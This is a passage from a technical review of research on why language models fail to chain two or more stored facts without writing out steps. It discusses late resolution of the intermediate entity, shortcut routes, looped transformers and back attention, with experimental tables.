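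GPT-J fails more often with each added hop. Running out of layers would produce this pattern, but extra hops also give a model more chances to go wrong for other reasons. Llama 3 8B fails equally often on three and four hops, which a strict limit on depth doesn't explain. Perhaps the four-hop answers are easier to guess, or the model reaches some of them without working through every hop.

Csordás and colleagues also studied how a larger model uses its additional layers. They trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, for every pair of layers. The predictions were most accurate between layers at the same relative depth. This suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers, but the result comes from only one pair of models.

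If that holds generally, adding layers wouldn't by itself fix late resolution, because the first hop would finish proportionally later and the layers that can retrieve the second fact would end at about the same relative depth. The readings from Biran and colleagues are compatible with this. In correct cases, the bridge entity became readable at t1 about 28% of the way up LLaMA 3 8B and 34% of the way up LLaMA 3 70B. Depth does have some benefit, though, since Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models scored higher across 132 base models on a public leaderboard, even after allowing for layer width.

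### Easy and hard kinds of fact

Some kinds of fact are much easier for language models to combine than others. A query tends to be easier when the bridge entity is a country than when it is a year, such as 1984 in the question "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" Yang and colleagues had already found strong signs of both hops when the bridge was a country identified by its national anthem, and almost none for other kinds of question.

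Depth alone can't produce such differences, because every query to a model passes through the same number of layers. The late-resolution account can explain them only if the model resolves years later than countries, or if its upper layers hold fewer facts about years. Both are plausible. A person's country is relevant to much of what a text might say next about them, so early layers may add it to the vector for the person's name more readily than they add an exact year of birth. Ordinary text also often uses countries as intermediate steps, as in "the president of his native France", and probably gives a model far less practice at working out a year and then recalling what happened in it.

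The small models trained on invented facts show why such practice could matter. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* found that their upper layers could not look up facts that had never served as second hops in training. On this explanation, the underlying cause is the lack of suitable training, and the model fails at a late layer because that is where it needed the training.

Shi's method of supplying a clean state at a chosen layer could test this separately for countries and years. If inserting a clean state for 1984 at an early layer made the Olympics question as easy as a question about a country, the original failure would be due to the year being resolved too late or to a badly formed bridge state. If the model still failed, it would have difficulty looking up facts from a year at any layer.

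How a model learned a fact also affects whether it can use that fact in a two-hop answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on synthetic facts, so the models could not have seen the combined answer before. They failed to combine two synthetic facts, but could succeed when one fact was synthetic and the other was natural. A model has the same number of layers for both kinds of question, so the number of layers alone can't explain the difference.

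The late-resolution account might explain why models fail to chain two synthetic facts if it also considers where training stores facts. Fine-tuning on plain statements may store a new fact only in the lower layers, where the model looks it up when answering single-fact prompts. The fact could then serve as a first hop but not as a second, and a chain of two synthetic facts always needs one of them as its second hop. Zhang and colleagues found this asymmetry when they edited facts in GPT-J's lower layers. If this explanation is right, a natural fact followed by a synthetic one should usually fail, while a synthetic fact followed by a natural one should often work. If both orders worked equally well, storage by layer would be a poor explanation, and the question would be why chains fail when the model knows the bridge entity only from fine-tuning.

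Models can also fail when they have nothing to recall. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on what it calls "arguably the simplest two-hop question", in which the model must follow a link to a person and then retrieve that person's birth year. The years are apparently given in the text, and there are three people to choose from, so guessing scores 33.3%. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. Changing the wording or answer format didn't help, and neither did several hybrid designs that combine attention with recurrent processing.

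If the birth year is in the prompt, the upper layers do not need to have stored it. Biran and colleagues' phrase, that later layers "lack the needed functionality", is broad enough to cover these failures too. Perhaps the attention sublayers that can look up a person's details in the text are in the lower layers, and the model identifies the person too late to use those layers. But *Physics of Language Models* does not report when the models identify the person, so late resolution is only one possible cause. Another is that the models have not learned to follow the link.

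### Two routes to the same answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found both a two-step route through Texas and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, operating in parallel.

The researchers replaced the model's MLP sublayers with a more readable substitute, which they trained to reproduce the sublayers' output using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the model's output, removed the weak connections, and grouped features with similar meanings.

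On the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for "capital" separately activate a group of features that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas features and this group together promote "Austin". The model can therefore start promoting the names of capitals before the features for the state are active.

The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features that promote capitals hardly changed. The model then named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model gave answers that were not capitals. They also recorded the California features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they replaced the Texas features with these, the model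 answered "Sacramento".

The replacement experiment is good evidence that the model uses the bridge entity in this example. If the answer had come only from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, changing Texas to California would not have produced Sacramento. Replacements needed a stronger intervention when the new bridge entity was not a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for such entities fit less naturally into the computation for this prompt.

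If a model has a shortcut alongside the two-step route, a late first hop may not decide whether it fails. Either route can raise the score of the right answer or of a wrong one. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for example, the song's direct associations might raise the score of Lennon himself. Resolving Lennon late would weaken the support for Yoko Ono, but a strong shortcut could still produce her name. A wrong answer could also outscore hers even if the model resolved Lennon in time. Such competition between answers could also explain the failed queries in which Patchscopes reads the right answer at t2.

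Other evidence suggests that many correct answers don't depend entirely on the bridge entity. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers removed the first fact. When Shi blocked attention to the bridge entity's position, three models lost fewer than half of their correct answers.

Shortcuts may therefore hide the effect of late resolution when correct and failed queries are compared. Suppose half of a model's successes come from shortcuts, and the bridge entity resolves early only in the other half. The average layer of resolution would then be higher across all successes than across those that needed the bridge entity, so the delay in failures would look smaller than it is. Since the filters that Biran and colleagues used don't remove every memorised association, this might help explain why they found a clear delay in only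 one of six models. This explanation would need checking, for example by suppressing the bridge entity and keeping only the successes that then fail.

Shortcuts explain a model's correct answers better than its wrong ones. If a failed query has no useful shortcut, the model could only have reached the answer by the sequential route, and the failure on that route still needs an explanation. If a misleading shortcut led the model to a wrong answer, the failure can be explained without late resolution of the bridge entity.

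The Dallas example doesn't show which of these possibilities is correct, because the model answered correctly. It was also chosen from the cases where the analysis worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then capture only a small part of what the model does.

### Larger and newer models

Newer models answer many more two-hop questions without written steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, published in January 2026, tested this with questions about facts that models already know and required an immediate answer. One type of question is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The bridge is 86, so the answer is radon.

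| Model | Two-hop questions correct | Three-hop questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

According to the post, earlier models had limited success, apart from spurious successes that came from memorisation and shortcuts. A question that has Tesla's age at death as its intermediate step is unlikely to have appeared in training with its answer, so memorisation is a less likely explanation for a correct answer.

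Gemini 3 Pro's results show that a model can often chain two facts, and sometimes three, before it writes anything. This is evidence against any claim that language models in general can't do a second lookup once they have the bridge entity. Late resolution could still explain some failures, as Biran and colleagues claimed, since Gemini 3 Pro missed 40% of the two-hop questions.

The drop from two hops to three gives a rough indication of whether these models run out of layers. A two-hop question requires one transition from one fact to the next, and a three-hop question requires two. If each transition succeeded independently at the two-hop rate, Gemini 3 Pro would answer $0.60^2 = 36\%$ of the three-hop questions, and Opus 4 would answer $0.31^2 \approx 10\%$. They actually answered 34% and 7%. A hard limit on the number of hops would cause a much steeper drop, so neither model seems to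 reach such a limit between two hops and three.

This calculation can't rule out a milder shortage of layers. Transitions are probably not independent, since a model that is good at one kind of question will tend to succeed at several steps of that kind. That would raise three-hop accuracy above the simple prediction, and a shortage of layers could be lowering it again. The two sets of questions may also differ in ways unrelated to length.

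Several differences could explain why one model answers two-hop questions better than another. The stronger model might resolve the first entity in a smaller share of its layers, leaving more for the second hop. It might have seen more facts used as second hops in training and learned to retrieve them in its upper layers. It might also form a cleaner representation of the bridge entity, or recall both facts at once, as Liu and colleagues propose. Only the first explanation has the bridge entity resolved earlier. Under the second, it is resolved just as late, but this does less harm because the upper layers can retrieve the second fact.

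Opus 4 did better at latent composition than its successor, Opus 4.5, so improving a model's general ability doesn't necessarily improve its latent composition. A difference in size or depth could be responsible, but Anthropic doesn't publish the number of layers in either model, and outside researchers can't patch their hidden states.

Researchers could take a family of open models in which two-hop accuracy rises with size and measure the relative depth at which each model resolves the bridge entity, along with the last layer at which supplying that entity still leads to the answer. If accuracy rose because larger models resolved the bridge entity earlier or could use it later, that would support the late-resolution account. If accuracy rose without a change in either layer, something other than timing must have limited the smaller models.

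## Models that pass through their layers again

Looped models provide another test of the late-resolution account. They run through the same layers more than once, so the layers that retrieve facts early in the first pass are available again in the second. If two-hop queries fail because the bridge entity is resolved too late for the remaining layers to retrieve the second fact, a looped model should answer more of them, and it should resolve the bridge entity in one pass and use it in the next. Weight sharing has already helped the small models trained on invented facts, and newer studies examine what happens between the passes.

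### The Imagine query in two passes

With two passes, a looped model could complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" like this:

1. In the first pass, the early layers enrich the vector at "Imagine" with facts about the song. Attention brings in "performer" from earlier in the sentence, and the model retrieves Lennon at that token.
2. An ordinary transformer would now have to predict the next word. The looped model sends every vector back to the first layer instead.
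3. In the second pass, the early layers receive a vector at "Imagine" that represents Lennon. They add facts about him, including his marriage, much as they would for the tokens of his name.
4. Attention at "is" uses "spouse" to extract Yoko Ono, and the model converts the resulting vector into its prediction.

On this account, it hardly matters how late in the first pass the model identifies Lennon. But the first pass has to represent him in a form that the first layer can process, and that layer otherwise receives only word vectors. The vector at "is" also has to keep the relation "spouse" until the second pass.

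### Repeated layers against additional layers

Looping adds depth and makes the added layers identical to the earlier ones. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects using small models trained from scratch. They used the same number of invented entities, relations and facts as Wang and colleagues, and again kept 5% of the facts out of all two-hop training examples.

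A four-layer block applied once never learned to answer two-hop queries built from these isolated facts. The same block learned after about 7,000 passes through the training data when applied twice, and after about 2,000 when applied four times. An ordinary eight-layer model does as much computation as the block applied twice, but its accuracy on these queries stayed at zero. Ordinary models with 8, 16 and 24 layers also learned shorter chains than looped models of the same total depth. These models therefore need to apply the layers that hold the facts again, and other extra processing is not enough. Back-patching alone could not establish this for pretrained models.

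Kohli and colleagues also used vocabulary projection to see when the bridge entity appears in the ordinary eight-layer model. They could read it at layer 5 for chained facts, but only from layer 7 for isolated facts, and for those the answer never appeared. They conclude that the model gets the first fact too late to use it for the second hop.

The late-resolution account predicts this pattern, but the conclusion is doubtful. Wang and colleagues used almost the same data and found the bridge entity present at layer 5 for isolated facts too. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, an ordinary model's failures came mostly from isolated second facts. If late arrival were the main problem, isolated first facts should have caused more of them.

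### A bridge entity in the wrong form

A looped model can retrieve every stored fact in every pass, yet it may still fail to combine two of them. Fu, Guo and colleagues investigated why in *DiscoLoop* (2026). They invented two separate groups of 500 entities, here called A and B, which share 50 relations. Each entity has ten facts, so each group has 5,000. The training data contained all 10,000 facts and 10,000 two-hop questions about group A, but no two-hop questions about group B. They then tested the models on 2,000 new questions about each group.

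| Model | New questions, group A | Questions, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, as deep as two passes | below 20% | about 0% |
| Looped, two passes | 71.1% | 8.3% |
| Looped, with the repair described below | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| DiscoLoop | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The plain looped model's failures on group B can't come from resolving the bridge entity too late or from missing facts. After one pass, the model completed every single-fact prompt correctly, so the second pass had access to the second fact. Vocabulary projection after the first pass gave the correct bridge entity a probability of 1.000 in both groups, so the model also had the bridge entity in time. On the two-hop questions it had trained on, the model had the answer only 8.8% of the time after one pass but always had it after two, so it usually completed the second hop in the second pass.

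The bridge entity was in the wrong form for the second pass. The block had learned to look up facts from token vectors, but in the second pass it received a hidden state quite different from the entity's token vector. The cosine similarity between the two was only 0.33 in group A and 0.27 in group B.

Fu and colleagues tested this with a repair that needs no training. Between the two passes, they took the hidden state $h$ at the first relation's token, where the bridge entity forms, and mixed in the vector of the word that $h$ most favoured:

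$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\text{Norm}\big(W_{\hat b}\big)$$

Here $\hat b$ is that word, $W_{\hat b}$ is its token vector, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the mixture. With $\alpha = 0.1$, accuracy on group B rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With $\alpha$ at about 0.5, accuracy was close to 100% on both groups. The repair doesn't change the stored facts or when the bridge entity is resolved, so the form of the bridge entity must account for nearly all of these failures.

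Shi had found badly formed representations of bridge entities in pretrained models, but the vector that makes those models output an entity's name was a poor target for the bridge state. This is compatible with the result from Fu and colleagues, because the model they trained uses one matrix for both input vectors and output scores, and the repaired state goes into the first layer, which normally receives vectors from that matrix. Shi aligned states in the middle of the network, where an entity's normal state differs from those vectors.

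Looping sometimes leaves a smaller mismatch. The looped model in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* represented a bridge entity much as it represented one named in the prompt. Training may explain the difference. Fu and colleagues supplied only two two-hop examples per fact in group A, fewer than that paper found necessary, so their model may have had too little practice at producing a reusable bridge entity.

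DiscoLoop makes the repair part of the architecture. After every pass except the last, it converts each hidden state into word probabilities $p_v$, averages the token vectors with these probabilities as weights, and adds the normalised result to the state:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,\text{Norm}\Big(\sum_v p_v W_v\Big)$$

The next pass receives both the original state and a cleaner version of the entity that state represents. In a test with English sentences such as "Finley's teacher's wife is", DiscoLoop correctly answered about 95% of the questions about group B, and the result held when the relations came before the name. With three passes, it correctly answered about 65% of three-hop questions about group B, while the plain looped model answered almost none.

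It is less clear how much this would help an ordinary language model. In the main experiment every entity is a single token, but in an ordinary model a name like "John Lennon" takes several, so no single token vector represents him. Fu and colleagues also trained models of 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of real text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for plain looping, but none of the seven tests the chaining of two stored facts.

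### How many passes a single fact takes

A second pass is less useful if the first lookup takes most of the passes. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, measured this with models that applied an 11-layer block four or eight times. Each model had memorised the birth city, university, employer, major and birth date of 20,000 to 100,000 invented people.

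The researchers trained a decoder for each pass to predict these attributes from the hidden state. If an attribute has $K$ equally likely values, they counted the readable information after pass $t$ as

$$M(t) = \log_2 K - \text{CE}(t)$$

where $\text{CE}$ is the decoder's cross-entropy in bits. With 200 possible cities, a decoder that only guesses scores zero, and a perfect one scores 7.64 bits. The table shows how many passes it took to reach 95% of the final score, averaged over the five attributes.

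| People memorised | Model with 4 passes | Model with 8 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 50,000 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 100,000 | 3.8 | 6.7 |

The final scores were practically the same in all six cases, so the models with more facts to store recalled them just as accurately, but later. With 100,000 people and four passes, recalling one fact took nearly the whole computation. If such a model had to chain two facts, it could run out of passes, just as an ordinary model could run out of layers.

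Training largely determines this schedule. These models were trained only on errors in their output after the last pass, so training did not reward finishing sooner. When Massoli and colleagues trained models to give the right answer after every pass, with a separate normalisation step for each pass, nearly all the information became readable after the first pass in all eight configurations they tried. The depth at which a model recalls a fact therefore depends partly on its training, and a late first hop need not reflect a limit on how quickly the layers can work.

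### Following the bridge entities along a chain

The same study contains the most direct test of whether a looped model resolves a bridge entity in one pass and uses it in the next. Massoli and colleagues used models that Kohli and colleagues had trained on chains of up to 13 or 22 facts, which linked 200 entities through 10 relations. The prompt gives the first entity and the relations, and the facts are stored in the weights. The researchers trained probes on the hidden states and could read the bridge entities one after another, in the order of the chain.

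Longer chains needed more passes. A model trained with six passes first reached 80% accuracy on 6-hop chains at pass 4 and on 12-hop chains at pass 6. A model trained with a varying number of passes first reached the same accuracy at passes 2 and 5, respectively, though it had also seen longer chains in training.

Each additional pass let the six-pass model solve questions with two or three more hops. Its block has four layers, so a hop takes between one and two layers, and the model often uses a bridge entity in the same pass that produced it. A model that repeats its layers may resolve one hop per pass, but it doesn't have to.

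To test whether the model uses the bridge entities that the probes can read, the researchers patched them. They ran the six-pass model on 10-hop chains and stopped it at the start of a pass. They then replaced the part of the hidden state that identifies the most recently resolved bridge entity with the same part from another chain that had the same remaining relations. If the model computes the rest of the chain from the bridge entity, its answer should now be the one that the substituted entity leads to.

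| Patch at the start of | Bridge entities resolved by then | Answer follows the new entity | Random patch of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 2 | 1 | 97.2% | 15.7% |
| Pass 3 | 3 | 94.3% | 18.8% |
| Pass 4 | 5 or 6 | 79.1% | 9.9% |
| Pass 5 | 8 | 88.4% | 20.8% |

One pass after the patch, the next two entities in the chain had usually changed as well. In a further check, the substituted state came from a chain that reaches the same entity by a different route. The model still gave the original answer in more than 99.5% of cases, so the later hops depend on which entity the state represents and hardly at all on how the model found it. This is good evidence for sequential processing, but it comes from one small model trained only on such chains.

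When stopped early, after two passes on a 6-hop chain, models trained with a varying number of passes gave the last bridge entity as their answer in 6 to 42.5% of cases, depending on the training run. Ordinary language models often make the same mistake on two-hop queries. A model that answers "John Lennon" when a query about a song asks for his spouse may have stopped one step short, although a strong direct association between the song and Lennon would produce the same answer.

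Further passes can also do harm. Kohli and colleagues found that the right answer's lead over competing answers grows up to some number of passes and then shrinks. It shrinks fastest in models trained with a fixed number of passes.

They also give a general warning about long chains. Their first models seemed to solve 80-hop chains after training on at most 40 hops. Patching showed that these models were mostly inferring the answer from the last few relations, which was possible because many starting points in the dataset led to the same final entity. For their main results, the researchers removed this shortcut by rebuilding the data so that no relation leads from two entities to the same one.

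### When the facts are in the prompt

The looped models above are small and were trained on artificial data. Ouro is a family of looped language models that were pretrained on ordinary text and apply their layers four times. In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, Mu and Wang (2026) studied two of them, Ouro-1.4B with 24 layers and Ouro-2.6B with 48. Their prompts describe four people, four boxes and four colours in lines such as "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue", and then ask "What color is in Bob's box?" The box is the bridge entity.

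Ouro can produce an answer after every pass, so Mu and Wang could score each pass separately. They counted an answer as correct if the model ranked the right option first among four.

| Model and question | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, person to box | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.4B, box to colour | 95.5% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 98.3% |
| 1.4B, two-hop | 58.3% | 76.3% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
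| 2.6B, person to box | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2.6B, box to colour | 99.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 2.6B, two-hop | 65.3% | 97.0% | 99.5% | 99.3% |

After the first pass, the models answer nearly every one-hop question correctly but get 42% and 35% of the two-hop questions wrong. By the third pass, they answer most of those correctly. The improvement is therefore specific to combining the two facts.

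To find out what the later passes add, the researchers moved parts of the attention computation from pass 3 into pass 1. An attention sublayer computes an "attention query" for the token gathering information, and a key and a value for each token it can read from. The match between the attention query and a token's key determines how much of that token's value the gathering token receives. In this task, the attention query at the last token should select the line about Bob's box, and the value should supply the colour.

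Mu and Wang took questions that a model got wrong after pass 1 and right after pass 3. They then reran pass 1, replacing the last token's attention queries in every layer with those from pass 3. This corrected 89.8% of the failures in Ouro-1.4B and 96.9% in Ouro-2.6B. Attention queries from a different question corrected only 23.7% and 20.6%, about the 25% expected from guessing among four colours.

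| Moved from pass 3 into pass 1 | Ouro-1.4B | Ouro-2.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention queries at the last token | 86.7% | 98.2% |
| Keys and values of the two relevant lines | 26.2% | 33.2% |
| The same, taken from another question | 20.9% | 9.4% |
| Keys and values of all earlier tokens | 13.7% | 11.2% |

The first pass evidently already encodes the facts well enough to answer the question, but it lacks an attention query that selects the right line. Back-patching needed a search over layer pairs for each question, whereas this patch uses one setting chosen in advance, because every layer in pass 3 has an exact counterpart in pass 1. But this patch is a much larger intervention, since it replaces 384 vectors in Ouro-1.4B and 768 in Ouro-2.6B and supplies every layer with the results of two further passes. The percentages also leave out any damage to answers that were already correct.

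The researchers tested whether the transplanted attention queries contain the answer itself, using pairs of prompts in which Bob has different boxes and the boxes hold different colours. They put the attention queries from one prompt into the other. If the queries contained the colour, the model should give the first prompt's answer, but it did so only 13.3% and 8.2% of the time. In 45% and 48% of cases, it gave the colour that the second prompt assigns to the first prompt's box. This suggests that the attention queries often specify the bridge entity. In Ouro-2.6B, however, another 35% of answers followed the position of the line in the prompt, so the model may partly rely on that position.

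A late attention query is also only part of the explanation. Reusing the last token's first-pass attention queries in all later passes removed the entire gain on two-hop questions, but so did reusing the first-pass values of the two relevant lines. The later passes also seem to revise what the model stores about the facts, perhaps because the new attention queries depend on it.

This study can't test whether upper layers lack facts that lower layers hold, because the facts are in the prompt and attention can read "Box D contains blue" from any layer in any pass. The failures after pass 1 must have another cause. One plausible cause is that the bridge entity reaches the last token too late to shape the attention query, but Mu and Wang can't confirm this because they did not locate where the model resolves the box. The results bear on whether the second hop waits for the first, but they don't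 show where Ouro stores facts such as Lennon's marriage.

The effect is also much weaker outside these artificial scenes. On questions about real passages, again with the facts in the prompt, late attention queries corrected 33.6% of Ouro-2.6B's failures, while late queries from another question corrected 19.4%. In Ouro-1.4B the two rates were almost the same (7.4% and 6.3%), even though looping raised that model's accuracy from 78.3% to 93.3%.

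### Letting lower layers read from higher ones

Back attention also lets a lower layer of a pretrained model without loops read hidden states from higher layers. Yu and colleagues proposed it after diagnosing failures in Llama2-7B. They studied 568 queries about family relations in the harder word order, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". Among only three candidate names, the model ranked the right one (Leopold) first in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity (Maria, Mozart's mother) first in 42.4%, and the person reached by skipping a step (Constanze, Mozart's own spouse) first in 5.3%.

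They traced the preference for the bridge entity to the token "mother". Its vector is the same as in "Mozart's mother is", where the upper layers prepare to output "Maria". In the failed queries, this information reaches the last token at around layer 28, in a network with layers 0 to 31. The few remaining layers raise the probability of "Leopold", but they raise that of "Maria" more.

Yu and colleagues describe this as partial agreement with Biran and colleagues. In their account, the bridge entity reaches the last token too late for most of the layers that could use it, which weakens the right answer. But the remaining layers still retrieve some of the second fact, so the right answer is still available, and the query fails because the bridge entity itself is a stronger candidate.

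Back attention works in three steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt once and keep the hidden states of all layers.
2. At one lower layer, compute attention queries from that layer's input $h_s$, and keys and values from the stored states $h_t$ of higher layers.
3. Add the result to the lower layer's input and run the model again from there.

The added term is

$$B = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{h_s W_Q\,(h_t W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d'}}\right) h_t W_V W_O$$

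where the $W$ matrices are new weights that the model has to learn and $d'$ is the size of the attention queries. Back-patching returns a state to the same token and needs someone to choose the layers. Back attention can bring in a state from another token, and learns which states to use. In one example, the last token of "Mozart's mother's spouse is" read mainly from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" and used the result at layer 6, the kind of transfer that should help if the bridge entity is late.

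A small experiment on sums supports the idea that returning results to a lower layer can replace depth. A one-layer transformer trained to add two or three numbers reached 83.8% accuracy, and a two-layer one reached 92.5%. One layer with back attention reached 93.8% with 57% of the two-layer model's parameters. The researchers also added back attention to the pretrained Llama-7B, testing each layer in turn and training only the new weights. Accuracy on three-number sums rose from 67.1% to a peak of 93.2% with back attention at layer 6, and the benefit declined steadily at higher layers. This fits the late-resolution account, although the decline may also occur because higher layers have fewer layers above them to read from.

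They then trained back attention at layer 6 of four models on five datasets. TwoHop contains the queries of Biran and colleagues, StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and the other three test arithmetic. Each cell gives accuracy before and after training.

| Model | TwoHop | StrategyQA | MultiArith | SVAMP | One-digit sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.5 → 47.8% | 65.1 → 86.2% | 21.1 → 88.9% | 55.7 → 69.3% | 72.7 → 97.0% |
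| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8 → 42.7% | 65.4 → 87.0% | 30.0 → 86.2% | 56.0 → 70.7% | 74.6 → 98.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.5 → 37.0% | 62.0 → 86.3% | 15.0 → 52.8% | 44.3 → 62.0% | 49.3 → 92.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.8 → 40.1% | 71.5 → 87.8% | 26.1 → 47.2% | 63.0 → 71.7% | 51.9 → 87.4% |

Two-hop accuracy rises roughly fourfold or more, but the table overstates the contribution of access to higher layers because only the "after" models were trained on the task. Training can teach a model the format of the questions, the kind of answer expected, or not to stop at the bridge entity. The main results don't include a model that received the same training and the same number of new weights but could read only from its current layer, so it is uncertain how much of the gain on TwoHop comes from making the bridge entity available to the lower layers.

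### Writing the bridge entity as text

Chain of thought also lets the model start again from the first layer, without any change to the model. Once the model has written "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", the second lookup starts at the same layer as it would for "The spouse of John Lennon is", so the upper layers don't need a second copy of the fact about his spouse.

Writing the name also puts it in a form that the early layers have processed throughout training. Regardless of the hidden state from which the model chose "Lennon", the next step begins with the ordinary vectors for the tokens of his name. The training-free repair in the DiscoLoop experiments does nearly the same thing internally. With $\alpha = 1$, it discards the hidden state and gives the second pass the vector of the most probable word.

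Looping and writing are closely related in theory too. Massoli and colleagues cite earlier work in which a looped model with $m$ passes can simulate $m$ steps of chain of thought. In practice, the hidden state that a looped model passes on can keep several candidates for the performer open, whereas writing a name commits the model to one. If that name is wrong, the second lookup starts from the wrong person. Writing also takes more computation, because the model has to generate every word of the intermediate steps, and Yu and colleagues give this as a reason for improving latent composition.

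A correct answer after chain of thought doesn't show why the model failed without it, because writing out the bridge entity's name fixes both late resolution and a badly formed bridge entity, and also lets the model use facts stored only in its lower layers. A wrong answer can be more informative. If a model writes "John Lennon" and still names the wrong spouse, even though it completes "The spouse of John Lennon is" correctly when given that prompt alone, neither late resolution nor a badly formed bridge entity can be the reason. This may be true of some of the LLaVA models, which gained little from naming the pictured entity first.
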